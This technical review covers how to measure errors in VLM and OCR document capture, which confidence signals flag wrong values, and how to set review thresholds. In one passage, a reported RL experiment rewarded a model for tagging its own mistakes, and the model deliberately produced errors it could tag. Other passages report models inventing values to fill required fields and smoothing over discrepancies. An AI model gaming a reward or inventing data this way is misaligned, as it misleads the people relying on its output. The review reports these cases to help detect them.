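The same thing happens when people type. In *Validation and psychometric properties of the commitment to hip protectors (C-HiP) index*, volunteers keyed paper surveys twice. The error rate was 1.02%, but 83.7% of the surveys had at least one difference between the two versions.

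Errors often aren't independent, though. A faint scan can spoil every field on a page, an unfamiliar layout can cause the same mistake on all of a supplier's invoices, and one skipped table row can shift all the values below it. When errors cluster like this, more documents are entirely correct than the formula predicts, and the rest contain more errors each.

*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports human typing errors that were concentrated in some records. At one research site, about 1.5% of the values had double-entry errors. Each participant had about 1,000 values, so if errors were independent, nearly every record would have contained one. Instead, 56% had none, and the others averaged 35 each. An operator should therefore count fully correct documents directly rather than estimate their number from field accuracy.

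### How many fields to test

Finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent fields is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean test of 300 fields gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 fields. If the test does find errors, the bound rises:

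| Errors found in 3,000 independent fields | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |

The bound applies only to the kind of item counted in the test. An invoice has one total due, so showing that fewer than 0.1% of totals are wrong takes about 3,000 invoices. Typists can key only the total on most of these invoices and every field on a smaller number.

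The bound is weaker when errors cluster in the same documents. Suppose 150 invoices with 20 fields each produce no errors. If errors are independent, the 3,000 fields give a bound of 0.1%. If errors always spoil a whole invoice at once, the test amounts to only 150 independent checks, and the bound is 2%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, so testing a few fields on each of many documents is more informative than testing many fields on a few.

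### What to report

On the Uruguayan pages in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, the mean and median CER ranked two systems in opposite orders. A report on a trial should include both, along with the failures that averages hide:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Median and mean CER | On a smaller set of pages with full transcripts |
| Extreme failures | Share of pages that are empty, stuck in a loop or above a CER fixed in advance, such as 50% |
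| Omissions | Printed values and line items missing from the output |
| Inventions | Blank fields that the system filled, and extra line items |
| Names, dates, amounts and identifiers | Field accuracy for each, with the number tested and the upper bound on errors |
| Whole documents | Share with every required field right |

These figures should also be broken down by document type and scan quality. A documented 3% failure rate on faxes is more useful to an operator than an average that mixes faxes with clean PDFs.

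### Planted cases

A random sample may contain very few misspelt names or wrong sums, although these are the cases where VLMs are most likely to change the text. The operator can add them by editing copies of real documents, then printing and scanning them in the usual way:

| Planted case | Right output | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier printed as "Nothern Pumps" | Nothern Pumps | "Northern Pumps" |
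| Unusual code, such as QX7-0O1l | The same characters | Swapped lookalikes, or a more regular code |
| Line items add up to 1,260 but the printed total is 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,260 |
| Blank purchase order number | Blank | An invented number, or one from another field |
| Total with one digit covered | The marker for illegible text | A complete amount |

Each planted case needs an unedited copy as a control. A system that marks everything illegible would pass the last test but fail on the control. Results from planted cases should stay out of the overall error rate, since the operator chose how many to include. The rule of three applies here too, so 60 blank fields correctly left blank still allow an invention rate of up to 5%.

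Tests on cheques show that contradictions and hidden values are worth planting in test documents. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, used 722 cheques on which the amount in figures differed from the amount in words. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the same amount for both in 4.0% to 9.7% of cases, depending on the model and the collection, hiding the discrepancy that a bank wants to find.

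The researchers then blacked out the figures on 124 of these cheques. The amounts in figures and in words agreed in 52% of Claude's outputs and 71% of GPT-4.1's. The models most likely copied the amount in words, though the agreement doesn't prove this. Both models are now old, so the test is more useful as a method to follow than as a guide to current error rates.

The output format can also cause a model to invent values. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models a social-media post with the number of replies but none of their text, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to fill a required JSON field. It never did so when given an "insufficient evidence" option, but the nine open models still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials with that option.

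Claude Opus 4.8 usually broke the format instead of filling the required fields, which a capture system may treat as a crash. Usman's inputs were text and the question required a judgement, so the percentages don't apply to invoices. They are still a strong reason to test blank fields with the same prompt and output format as the live system.

### How accurate people are

The realistic alternative to a capture system is a person typing, and people make mistakes too. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008:

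| Method | Fields wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One person types from a form | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% |
| Two people type, a third settles differences | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% |
| A person finds the values in medical records | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% |

By this measure, a system with 99.5% field accuracy is worse than a single typist. If errors are again assumed to be independent, a typist who gets 0.29% of fields wrong would enter about 94% of 20-field documents fully correctly, compared with 90.5% for the system.

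But typing from a form is easier than capturing data from varied invoices, where a person also has to find the right value. The last row of the table is closer to that task, though medical records are much messier than invoices. A fair human error rate for invoices is probably between 0.29% and 6.57%, a range too wide to determine whether a particular system is more accurate than a person.

The pooled figures are also rough. Most of the studies had no comparison group, and single-entry error rates ranged from 0.04% to 6.5%. Garza and colleagues warn that different ways of counting can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The scanning results predate VLMs, so they are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

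Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, compared the three methods on the same 398 patient questionnaires. On tick boxes, single entry produced eight errors, and double entry and machine reading produced one each. The eight errors are 0.04% of the 21,608 boxes but 0.17% of the 4,776 questions, so the error rate depends on whether a field means a box or a question. On handwritten numbers, machine reading produced three errors in 297 digit fields. The confidence interval for that error rate, 0.2% to 2.9%, was too wide to show whether the machine was worse than the typists.

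Ordinary office work may be less careful than a clinical trial. According to a directive from the US Taxpayer Advocate, published by Tax Notes, about 22% of the tax returns transcribed in the previous year contained transcription errors. This is a rate per return, not per field, so it can't be compared directly with the rates in the table.

The pooled error rate for double entry is 0.14%, higher than the 0.1% that a large test might aim to establish. Some apparent system errors will therefore be typing errors in the reference values, so someone should check the page whenever the system's output and the reference value disagree. The organisation can then use the corrected values to score its own staff's pre-trial entries for the same documents, which gives a better human baseline than any published average.

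## Signals that a captured value may be wrong

Once a system is live, nobody has the correct value of each field to compare with its output, so the operator needs other signals of error, such as a confidence score or a second reading. A useful signal gives wrong values lower scores than right ones. Ideally, its scores are also calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the values scored 90% are right.

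### Ranking and calibration

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct values score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct value scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scores that rank every correct value above every wrong one give an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

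Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence scores are from actual accuracy, with zero meaning perfect calibration. Values with similar scores are grouped, and ECE is the average gap between each group's average score and the share of its values that are right, weighted by group size.

A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Here are three invented signals for the same ten values, eight right and two wrong:

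| Signal | Score of each right value | Score of each wrong value | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Signal A separates right values from wrong ones perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated, since none of the values it scores at 85% is right. Signal B scores every value at 80%, and 80% of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which two to check.

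An operator can repair signal A, but not signal B, by mapping each score to the frequency observed in a set of values already known to be right or wrong. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) did this with a signal for invoice fields. The ECE fell from 0.199 to 0.034, while the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.928 to 0.926.

Good AUROC and ECE figures can mislead when nearly everything being scored is wrong. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) had a small VLM mark where on the page each extracted value came from. On one set of forms, only 1.9% of the marked places were right. A classifier that scored these places reached an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006, largely because it could give almost all of them a low score, and it would have accepted about 1% of them.

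### Eight signals on the same invoices

Kumar's experiment is useful because it compares many signals on the same values. GPT-4o extracted 1,339 fields from business invoices and got about 27% of them wrong. Kumar used 1,072 fields to train classifiers that predict whether a value is right, and the other 267 to test them:

| Signal | Trained on labelled values? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | No | 0.692 |
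| Average token probability | No | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five samples | No | 0.744 |
| Position and sharpness of the text | Yes | 0.814 |
| Agreement between two different prompts | Yes | 0.828 |
| Token probabilities and entropy | Yes | 0.880 |
| Comparison with OCR output | Yes | 0.896 |
| All of the trained signals together | Yes | 0.928 |

At a threshold of 0.5, average token probability and stated confidence let every value through, including all the wrong ones.

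The first prompt names a field and asks for its value, which encourages the model to invent one when the field is missing. The second asks the same model for whatever values stand out in the document, so it is more likely to leave some out. A value that appears only in response to the first prompt is therefore more suspect. Adding the second prompt raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928.

Kumar concludes that most errors come from the document rather than the model, because the OCR features outperformed the token probabilities. But the difference is only 0.016, and the test included only about 71 wrong values, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap between a plain average of the token probabilities (0.705) and the trained version (0.880) is more informative. A plain average discards much of the information in token probabilities, though the trained version also used both prompts and the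 type of field.

The paper also reports 99.1% accuracy among the 80% of values with the highest scores, which is impossible because only 73.4% of all the values were right. Even a perfect ranking would give about 92% (73.4/80). The abstract gives the same 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which must cover less than 80% of the values.

### Scores from a traditional OCR engine

A traditional OCR engine's score for a word need not be a probability, as Smith's account of Tesseract showed. The engine also scores only the text it finds, so a line it misses has no score. When a VLM has produced the value, the OCR score indicates at most that the print is legible, not that the VLM copied it.

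Kumar's 0.896 is for the full classifier, which uses more than the engine's own scores, so it doesn't show how well those scores would do alone. The classifier's two most important features measure whether two readers agree. The paper's feature list defines them as the share of OCR readings near the value that closely match it.

Comparing a value with OCR text is a good check by itself, because a traditional engine has a weaker language prior. If a VLM writes "House" and the engine reads "Hause", the mismatch is a reason to look at the page. On one set of printed forms, a classifier using only OCR matching beat Harikrishnan and colleagues' VLM-based system. At a 50% threshold, the OCR-only classifier accepted 87% of the values, and 84.6% of those were right. The VLM-based system accepted 74%, and 81.7% of those were right.

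Searching the OCR text for an extracted value fails when the extractor changes the value's format. On more varied documents, this search found no match for 7.5% of the fields, and for 688 of the 1,263 values in one currency column. The search also doesn't catch a value that is on the page but was put in the wrong field, such as a subtotal returned as the total.

### Token probabilities and entropy

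To score a whole field, software has to combine the probabilities of its tokens. *Native Association* (2026), which describes a system that reads the numbers on players' jerseys, uses the geometric mean:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the field's k tokens. If a model writes "1,480.00" as eight tokens, one per character, the 8 might have a probability of 0.60 and every other token 0.99. The geometric mean is then 0.93, which looks safe, but the lowest probability is 0.60 and the product of all eight is 0.56. Averaging makes the one doubtful digit harder to detect, and this effect grows with the length of the value.

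*Native Association* found that the choice between these methods made no real difference for jersey numbers, which are only one or two tokens long. For document fields, *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) found that the probability of the first token was consistently a better signal than the mean. Perhaps the model selects one of several candidate values with the first token and then copies the rest. However, the first token's probability would not reveal the doubtful 8 in the example.

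Forcing the output into a format such as JSON can distort the token probabilities. The software blocks any token that would break the format and redistributes its probability among the rest, so a token may score nearly 100% because the likely alternatives were blocked. *Native Association* avoids this by running the finished text through the model again without the block. The second run requires access to the model and adds about 10% to the generation time. Commercial services generally don't return token probabilities unless the customer requests them, and some may not offer them.

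Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens:

H = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y)

The sum covers every token y the model could write next. If the model gives 50% each to "3" and "8", the entropy is 1 bit, and if it is certain, the entropy is 0. In the earlier smudge example, the wrong digit in the serial number and the right letter in "due" both had a probability of 87%, so the entropy is 0.56 bits in each case.

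In *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, Kaltchenko (2025) used entropy to show reviewers which parts of a transcription to check. GPT-4o transcribed scanned pages of mathematics, and its interface returned the five or ten most probable tokens at each step. Kaltchenko pooled the remaining probability into one extra category, which can lower the calculated entropy but not raise it. The software then averaged the entropy over short runs of text, typically ten tokens, and coloured the runs with the highest averages. The vast majority of the transcription errors fell in the coloured runs. The test used only a few hand-picked pages, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't give a reliable error rate.

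A single entropy threshold for the whole page would probably work badly. *Reading or Reasoning?* found that entropy is often about ten times as high in tables and formulas as in plain text. A threshold set for paragraphs would flag most of a table, and one set for tables would miss errors in paragraphs.

Token probabilities can also fail completely as a sign of whether an answer is right. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about pictures with an average confidence of 0.999 but got only 55.6% right. On another task, a much smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, was right 92.2% of the time, though its confidence was mostly between 0.37 and 0.63. These weren't document tasks, but they show that a confidence score means little until someone has tested it with the particular model and kind of material.

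### Confidence the model states in words

The simplest way to collect a signal is to prompt the model to write a number next to each value, such as a confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any service and costs almost nothing. But the model generates the number as text, just as it generates the value, and nothing ensures that it reflects what is in the image.

How well confidence scores flag wrong values depends heavily on the model. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* tested seven VLMs on 1,346 artificially degraded versions of documents, using both stated confidence and token probabilities. It is the largest of these tests on documents, with more than 70,000 extracted values. Results ranged from near-perfect calibration to severe overconfidence. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones gave better confidence estimates, and supplying OCR text along with the image also helped.

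A newer or more accurate model is not necessarily better at estimating whether its own answers are correct. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading language models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a model that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly. More reasoning generally helped. The questions were text only, so the results don't show how well calibrated the models are on bad scans.

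A single confidence score also combines different kinds of uncertainty. Xiao, Xu and Gan point out in *VL-Calibration* that a VLM can misread the image or reason badly from a correct reading, and that its estimate of how well it has seen the image often depends mostly on its language prior. This could matter for an invoice with a faded total.

A variation is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the reply "True". In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026), this method was the best overall at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, though another was better calibrated. The methods' overall ranking was the same in English and Chinese, but this method's AUROC was lower in Chinese for four of the five models. A company that tests a signal on English invoices should therefore test it again on Chinese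 ones.

### Asking the same model several times

Repeated sampling runs the model on the same page several times, choosing tokens at random, and uses the level of agreement between runs as a confidence score. This reveals values that vary from run to run. Five runs allow only six possible scores, from zero to five in agreement, and cost five times as much as one. In Kumar's test, repeated sampling performed slightly better than averaging token probabilities.

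It misses an error that the model makes every time. The smudged serial number shows why. With an 87% chance of writing the wrong 8 in each run, five runs all return the wrong number with probability:

0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

If a model has an 87% chance of returning the same wrong value on each run, five independent runs will all agree on that value about half the time, giving it a perfect agreement score. At 99% per run, this happens 95% of the time. More runs don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of a misleading probability. If the software always takes the most probable token, every run should return the same text, so agreement doesn't show whether the value is correct.

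### Geometric Risk Control

Changing the image slightly gives the model new evidence on each run. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, use this to decide whether to release a reading or send it for review. The model always takes the most probable token, so any difference between readings comes from the image. The procedure, published in March 2026, has four steps:

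1. Make five views of a cropped piece of text: the original and four copies that the software has shifted, cropped or resized slightly.
2. Have the model read each view, and standardise spaces and capitals where they don't matter.
3. Discard any reading too long to fit the visible text, and stop unless at least three remain.
4. Release the most common reading if it has no tie, at least half of the remaining readings match it exactly, and the others are close to it on average.

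The system measures closeness by average distance, which is the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer string, averaged over all the remaining readings. The limit is 0.4. Suppose three views give "1,480.00", one gives "1,430.00" and one starts a repetition loop. The length check removes the looping reading. Of the four left, 75% agree, and the average distance is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/8)/4, or about 0.03, so the system releases "1,480.00". If all five views had given "1,430.00", it would have released that.

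Gong and colleagues tested the method on IIIT5K, a set of 3,000 cropped words from photographs. They defined an extreme failure as a character error rate (CER) of 200% or more. For comparison, they also withheld the readings with the lowest average token probability, choosing a threshold to release about the same share. The table gives extreme failures per thousand released readings, with the share released in brackets:

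| Model | Everything released | Token-probability threshold | Geometric Risk Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 33.7 (100%) | 19.6 (90.0%) | 0.3 (89.5%) |
| Gemma3 | 3.7 (100%) | 2.2 (95.8%) | 0.0 (94.9%) |
| GLM-OCR | 3.7 (100%) | 2.2 (94.8%) | 0.7 (95.7%) |

For LLaVA-Phi3, that means about 101 extreme failures without the check and about one with it. The paper's text prints some of these figures with a percent sign, such as "19.6%", which makes them look ten times as large.

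The check took 4.5 times as long as a single reading. Using three views took 2.7 times as long and left no extreme failures, but released only 85.4% of the readings. Seven views gave almost the same result as five. Requiring at least 90% of the readings to agree also removed the last extreme failure, but cut the share released to 67.7%.

This is strong evidence that the method catches runaway text. It is much weaker at catching ordinary misreadings, since only 76.7% of the LLaVA-Phi3 readings it released were exactly right, compared with 13.2% of those it withheld. The models were also small, and the less error-prone ones had few extreme failures to remove. Single words are much easier to compare than whole pages, where one different comma would break exact agreement, so cropped fields, such as the total on an invoice, are the natural place to try the method in document capture.

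### Asking a different model

Two models are less likely to make the same mistake than two runs of one model. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that correct transcriptions of a page are nearly identical, while wrong ones tend to differ. The method compares the models' outputs, accepts or merges them if they are close, and otherwise sends the page to a stronger model.

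The paper's entropy formula doesn't behave as described. It converts the similarities between outputs into shares and takes the entropy of the shares. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, as they are when all the outputs match. The paper's example gives 1.09 for three outputs that nearly agree, and three identical outputs would give 1.10. The average edit distance between outputs serves the same purpose and is zero when they match.

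The team tested the signal on 1,000 PDF pages whose transcriptions people had scored for accuracy. The alternative was to ask another model to rate each transcription against its page. Comparing outputs sorted the transcriptions into four quality bands with an F1 of 48.0 to 51.3, depending on the second model, against 36.1 to 40.0 for the ratings. The 42.1% improvement in the paper's summary is the relative gain with one of the three second models, and the gains with the other two were 20.0% and 28.1%.

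The advantage of comparing outputs came from the worse pages. In the lowest band, comparing outputs scored 65 to 70, while asking for a rating scored 48 to 55. In the top band, ratings did better with two of the three models, scoring 72 against 57 with GPT-4o. Disagreement between outputs therefore seems to be a better reason to reject a page than agreement is to accept one.

Agreement between models is most misleading when they share a source of error. Many of the VLMs that Lee and colleagues tested repair unusual text, and two such models will probably both change "Nothern Pumps" to "Northern Pumps". Two models that correct arithmetic could easily return the same wrong total.

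Even a small overlap in two systems' errors can make them agree on a wrong value much more often. Suppose each system gets 2% of values wrong. If their errors are independent and, when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong value one time in ten, they agree on a wrong value in 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.004%, of cases. If instead a tenth of each system's errors come from a shared tendency to make the same mistakes, they agree on a wrong value in at least 0.2% of cases, 50 times as many.

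The second reader should therefore be as different as possible from the first. Pairing a VLM with a traditional engine makes more sense than pairing two VLMs, provided the engine can read the documents. If it misreads a quarter of the words, the two will disagree on nearly every page. Zhang, Liang and colleagues report that merging outputs from one family of models still raised accuracy by 1.1% to 1.8% on average, but this gain doesn't show how often related models agree on a wrong answer.

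### Training a model to bracket doubtful text

A model can also mark doubtful passages as it writes them. *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* (Guan et al., ICLR 2026) describes a VLM trained to tag words it is likely to have got wrong. The tags in *Seeing is Believing?* mark characters that are hard to see, whereas these mark likely errors, so a word the model guesses correctly from context needs no tag. That suits a search index better than an archive that has to distinguish legible text from restored text.

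A summary by the website Paper Notes explains the training. The researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribe damaged images, compared the results with the correct text, and placed tags around the model's own mistakes. The model learned from these examples and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = (1 − e) + λ × η × e × F

Here e is the error rate, and F measures how well the tags match the errors, from 0 to 1. The factor η is normally 1 but drops to 1/2 if the output is much too long or too short, and λ is 0.9. A transcript with no errors scores 1. One with an error rate of 0.2 and perfect tags scores 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.98, so making an extra mistake and tagging it never raises the score.

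With λ at 1, both transcripts would receive the same reward. When the researchers tried this setting, the model began to produce errors that it could tag. Its tagging score rose to 0.811, but its word accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.767. The same effect could occur in other systems that are rewarded for flagging their mistakes.

The test images were pages of old books with artificial blur, noise and covered areas. The table gives the F1 of each method at marking the wrong words:

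| Method | F1 for wrong words | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, entropy threshold | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Disagreement among five models | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The trained model tagged 62% of its wrong words. Together with the F1 score, this implies that about three quarters of the tagged words were wrong. In 100 words from these images, roughly 16 would be wrong, and six of those would have no tag. The tags are a good guide to where a reviewer should start, but untagged text still needs checking. The commercial models in the table are old, and none had been trained to do this kind of tagging.

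### Probes of internal activations

A model's internal vectors may contain signs of an error that don't appear in its output. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect these signs. Its developer runs the model on examples with known answers, saves the vectors from one or more layers, and trains the probe to predict which answers are wrong. The trained probe uses vectors from the run that produced the answer, so the model doesn't have to run again.

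Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compared probes with other signals on questions about text in photographs, documents and videos. The measure was the share of cases in which a method rightly kept a correct answer or rightly withheld a wrong one:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
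| Agreement among five samples | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Model trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Vote of the five best single-layer probes | 0.750 | 0.727 |

Qwen answered only about 43% of the questions correctly, so a rule that withheld every answer would have made the right decision about 57% of the time. The probes do clearly better but still make the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

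On three of the four question sets, the best probes read the middle layers rather than the last. This fits Shu and colleagues' finding that a middle layer sometimes favours the right token when the final output is wrong. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar contrast between internal and stated confidence in two small models reading degraded images.

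Probes do worse on material unlike their training examples. When Yao and colleagues trained Qwen's probes on charts, maps and web pages, the probes averaged 0.537 on the other three sets, compared with 0.680 for repeated sampling. Probes trained on the most varied set did better than sampling, scoring 0.668 compared with 0.631.

Harikrishnan and colleagues found the same weakness on business documents. Customers can't see inside a commercial model, so the researchers paired one with a small open model. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values, a Qwen model receives the page and the values and marks where each value came from, and a classifier takes the Qwen model's vectors as input. Replacing Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 produced much the same pattern of results.

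On familiar kinds of document, adding the vectors to the token statistics raised the AUROC for detecting wrong values from 0.730 to 0.914. On an unfamiliar set of shareholding notices, the AUROC was 0.543, barely above chance. The vectors still contained the information, but the classifier relied on the wrong pattern. In a version that had learned to mark locations better, labelling about 120 fields from the new documents improved the detection of wrong locations. The AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on another set of forms.

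A probe can also pick up confidence that comes from the language prior. The method in *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) addresses this by comparing the model's state with the real image and with a blank one, and penalising confidence that stays high when the image is blank. It resembles image gain, but uses the comparison to train a probe instead of scoring each token. It is not yet known whether the method would catch an invented invoice line. Harikrishnan and colleagues couldn't study invented values with their own probes because their extractor produced too few of them.

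## Deciding which values to accept without human review

The operator sets a threshold on the score, and the software accepts values that score at or above it and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of values the software accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted values. If it accepts 800 of 1,000 values and 8 of the 800 are wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 1%.

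Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone, because a system can get its selective risk close to zero by accepting almost nothing. Raising the threshold never increases coverage. Lonkar (2026) notes in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that it doesn't necessarily reduce selective risk, since some wrong values may have very high scores.

### A threshold based on cost

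Suppose that a value has probability q of being right, that accepting a wrong value costs L, and that a review costs c. Accepting the value has an expected cost of (1 − q)L. Lonkar assumes that a reviewed value is still wrong with probability r, so review has an expected cost of c + rL. Review is cheaper when:

c + rL < (1 − q)L, so q < 1 − r − c/L

Treating r as the same for every value makes sense if the reviewer types the value afresh from the page. It fits less well if the reviewer only checks the model's value, since most of those values are already right. If such a reviewer catches a share k of the wrong values and never spoils a right one, review costs c + (1 − k)(1 − q)L, and the rule becomes:

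q < 1 − c/(kL)

The table applies both rules to the invented error costs from the section on measuring errors. A review takes 30 seconds of a clerk's time at €30 an hour, or €0.25. The software should accept a value only if its probability of being right is at least the figure shown:

| Field | Cost per error | Reviewer retypes, 0.3% wrong | Reviewer checks, catches 80% | Reviewer checks, catches 30% |
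|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total due | €400 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Due date | €20 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| Supplier address | €2 | 87.2% | 84.4% | 58.3% |

With a single threshold for all fields, an organization would therefore either accept expensive errors in totals or pay people to check addresses that aren't worth checking. The last column also implies that when reviewers are bad at finding errors, the cheapest policy is to send them fewer values, even though the records then contain more mistakes. Improving the review may be a better response than lowering the threshold.

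These rules need calibrated probabilities, and at 99.9% an operator needs thousands of known values to find out whether a score is calibrated.

### How OCBC combined three kinds of evidence

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, describes a way to produce such a probability and set a threshold on it. A VLM first extracts the fields from the page image. An OCR engine reads the same page, and the software searches the OCR text for each extracted value. A missing value is strong evidence of an error. If a value appears several times, its source is ambiguous.

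The first group of signals concerns legibility. The software measures the sharpness, contrast and height of the print where the value appears, and how far the VLM's reading differs from the OCR text. It also counts easily confused characters, such as 0 and O, and uses the confidence reported in the VLM's output.

The second group concerns position. The software finds the nearest label, preferably to the left on the same line, and calculates:

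offset = (centre of value − centre of label) / height of label

In the OCR record shown earlier, the centre of the amount is 139 pixels to the right of the centre of "due:". The word is 31 pixels high, so the horizontal offset is about 4.5 times its height. Scanning at twice the resolution doubles both pixel counts and leaves the offset unchanged. The software looks up the 50 past documents whose text covers the most similar parts of the page and calculates how common this offset is for the field. If the layout is unfamiliar, it instead uses the field's position across all documents.

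The third group covers validation. The software checks formats, dates, currency codes, checksums and sums, and whether a second VLM returns the same value.

A program called LightGBM combines all 34 signals into one probability that a value is correct. It builds a series of small decision trees from values already known to be right or wrong, with each tree correcting the errors of the ones before it. When the two VLMs disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher probability instead of rejecting both.

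Jin and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 500 real invoices (DocILE), 200 synthetic invoices (FATURA) and 200 advertising order forms (VRDU). The AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks right values above wrong ones, rose from 0.54–0.74 for the models' own signals to 0.90–0.99. Coverage rose even more. Ranges in the table cover the two VLMs:

| Documents | Stated confidence, 10% error target | Combined score, 10% target | With second VLM, 10% target | With second VLM, 5% target |
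|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | 0.1–1.6% | 39.3–42.6% | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| FATURA | 0.1–7.0% | 66.3–70.5% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| VRDU | 0.1–2.9% | 60.5–66.9% | 70.8% | 41.3% |

At a 10% error target, the full system accepted 49–72% of fields, compared with 0.1–7.0% using stated confidence. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because its score was trained on labelled values and the stated confidence was not. But training can't make a signal useful if it barely separates right values from wrong ones, so most of the gain probably comes from the additional evidence. Position had about 49% of the influence on the combined score, legibility 39% and validation the rest.

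### The errors in the OCBC test

Only 52–64% of the raw extractions matched the reference values, far below what most companies would put into production. This low starting accuracy makes large improvements from filtering easier to achieve.

In most of the four errors that Jin and colleagues describe in detail, the model returned the wrong item from the page rather than misreading characters. On one page, Gemini returned "08/06/2020" as the issue date with a stated confidence of 0.995. That date was legible, but it was the print date in the footer. The combined score gave it a probability of 0.083 and Qwen's correct date 0.943. In the second error, a model returned the payer instead of the billed customer, and in the third, an employee instead of the supplier. In the fourth, a model added a radio station's call sign to a company name.

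Checking a value's position is a good way to detect such errors, but it can't detect a changed digit in the right place. For that, the system has to rely on the OCR text and the second VLM. The study doesn't report how often the system catches these changed digits.

The matching rules also count some wrong dates as correct. The date rule splits each date into its numbers and accepts a match if the two dates share at least two of them. As described, it would accept 12/05/2026 as a correct reading of 12/03/2026, since both contain 12 and 2026. A company that needs accurate due dates would have to recalibrate with a stricter rule.

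### What Learn-Then-Test guarantees

To set its threshold, the OCBC system uses Learn-Then-Test, a statistical method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. The operator chooses α, the highest acceptable error rate, and δ, the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold whose true error rate is higher. The method then guarantees:

P(selective risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The method needs a calibration set, which is a sample of extracted values that people have marked as right or wrong. In one version, the operator lists candidate thresholds in advance, and the software tests them from the strictest to the most lenient. For each threshold, it calculates the probability of seeing as few errors as it did if the true error rate were α, the highest rate the operator will accept. The threshold passes if this probability is at most δ, the accepted risk of choosing a threshold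 whose error rate exceeds α. The software stops at the first failure and can use any threshold that passed.

Here is an invented example with α = 5% and δ = 10%:

| Threshold | Values accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Probability of so few errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.7% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 6.2% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 26% | Fail |

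At a threshold of 0.90, the observed error rate is below the 5% target. But a system with a true error rate of 5% would do at least as well 26% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to show that the true rate is below 5%. The software selects a threshold of 0.95 instead.

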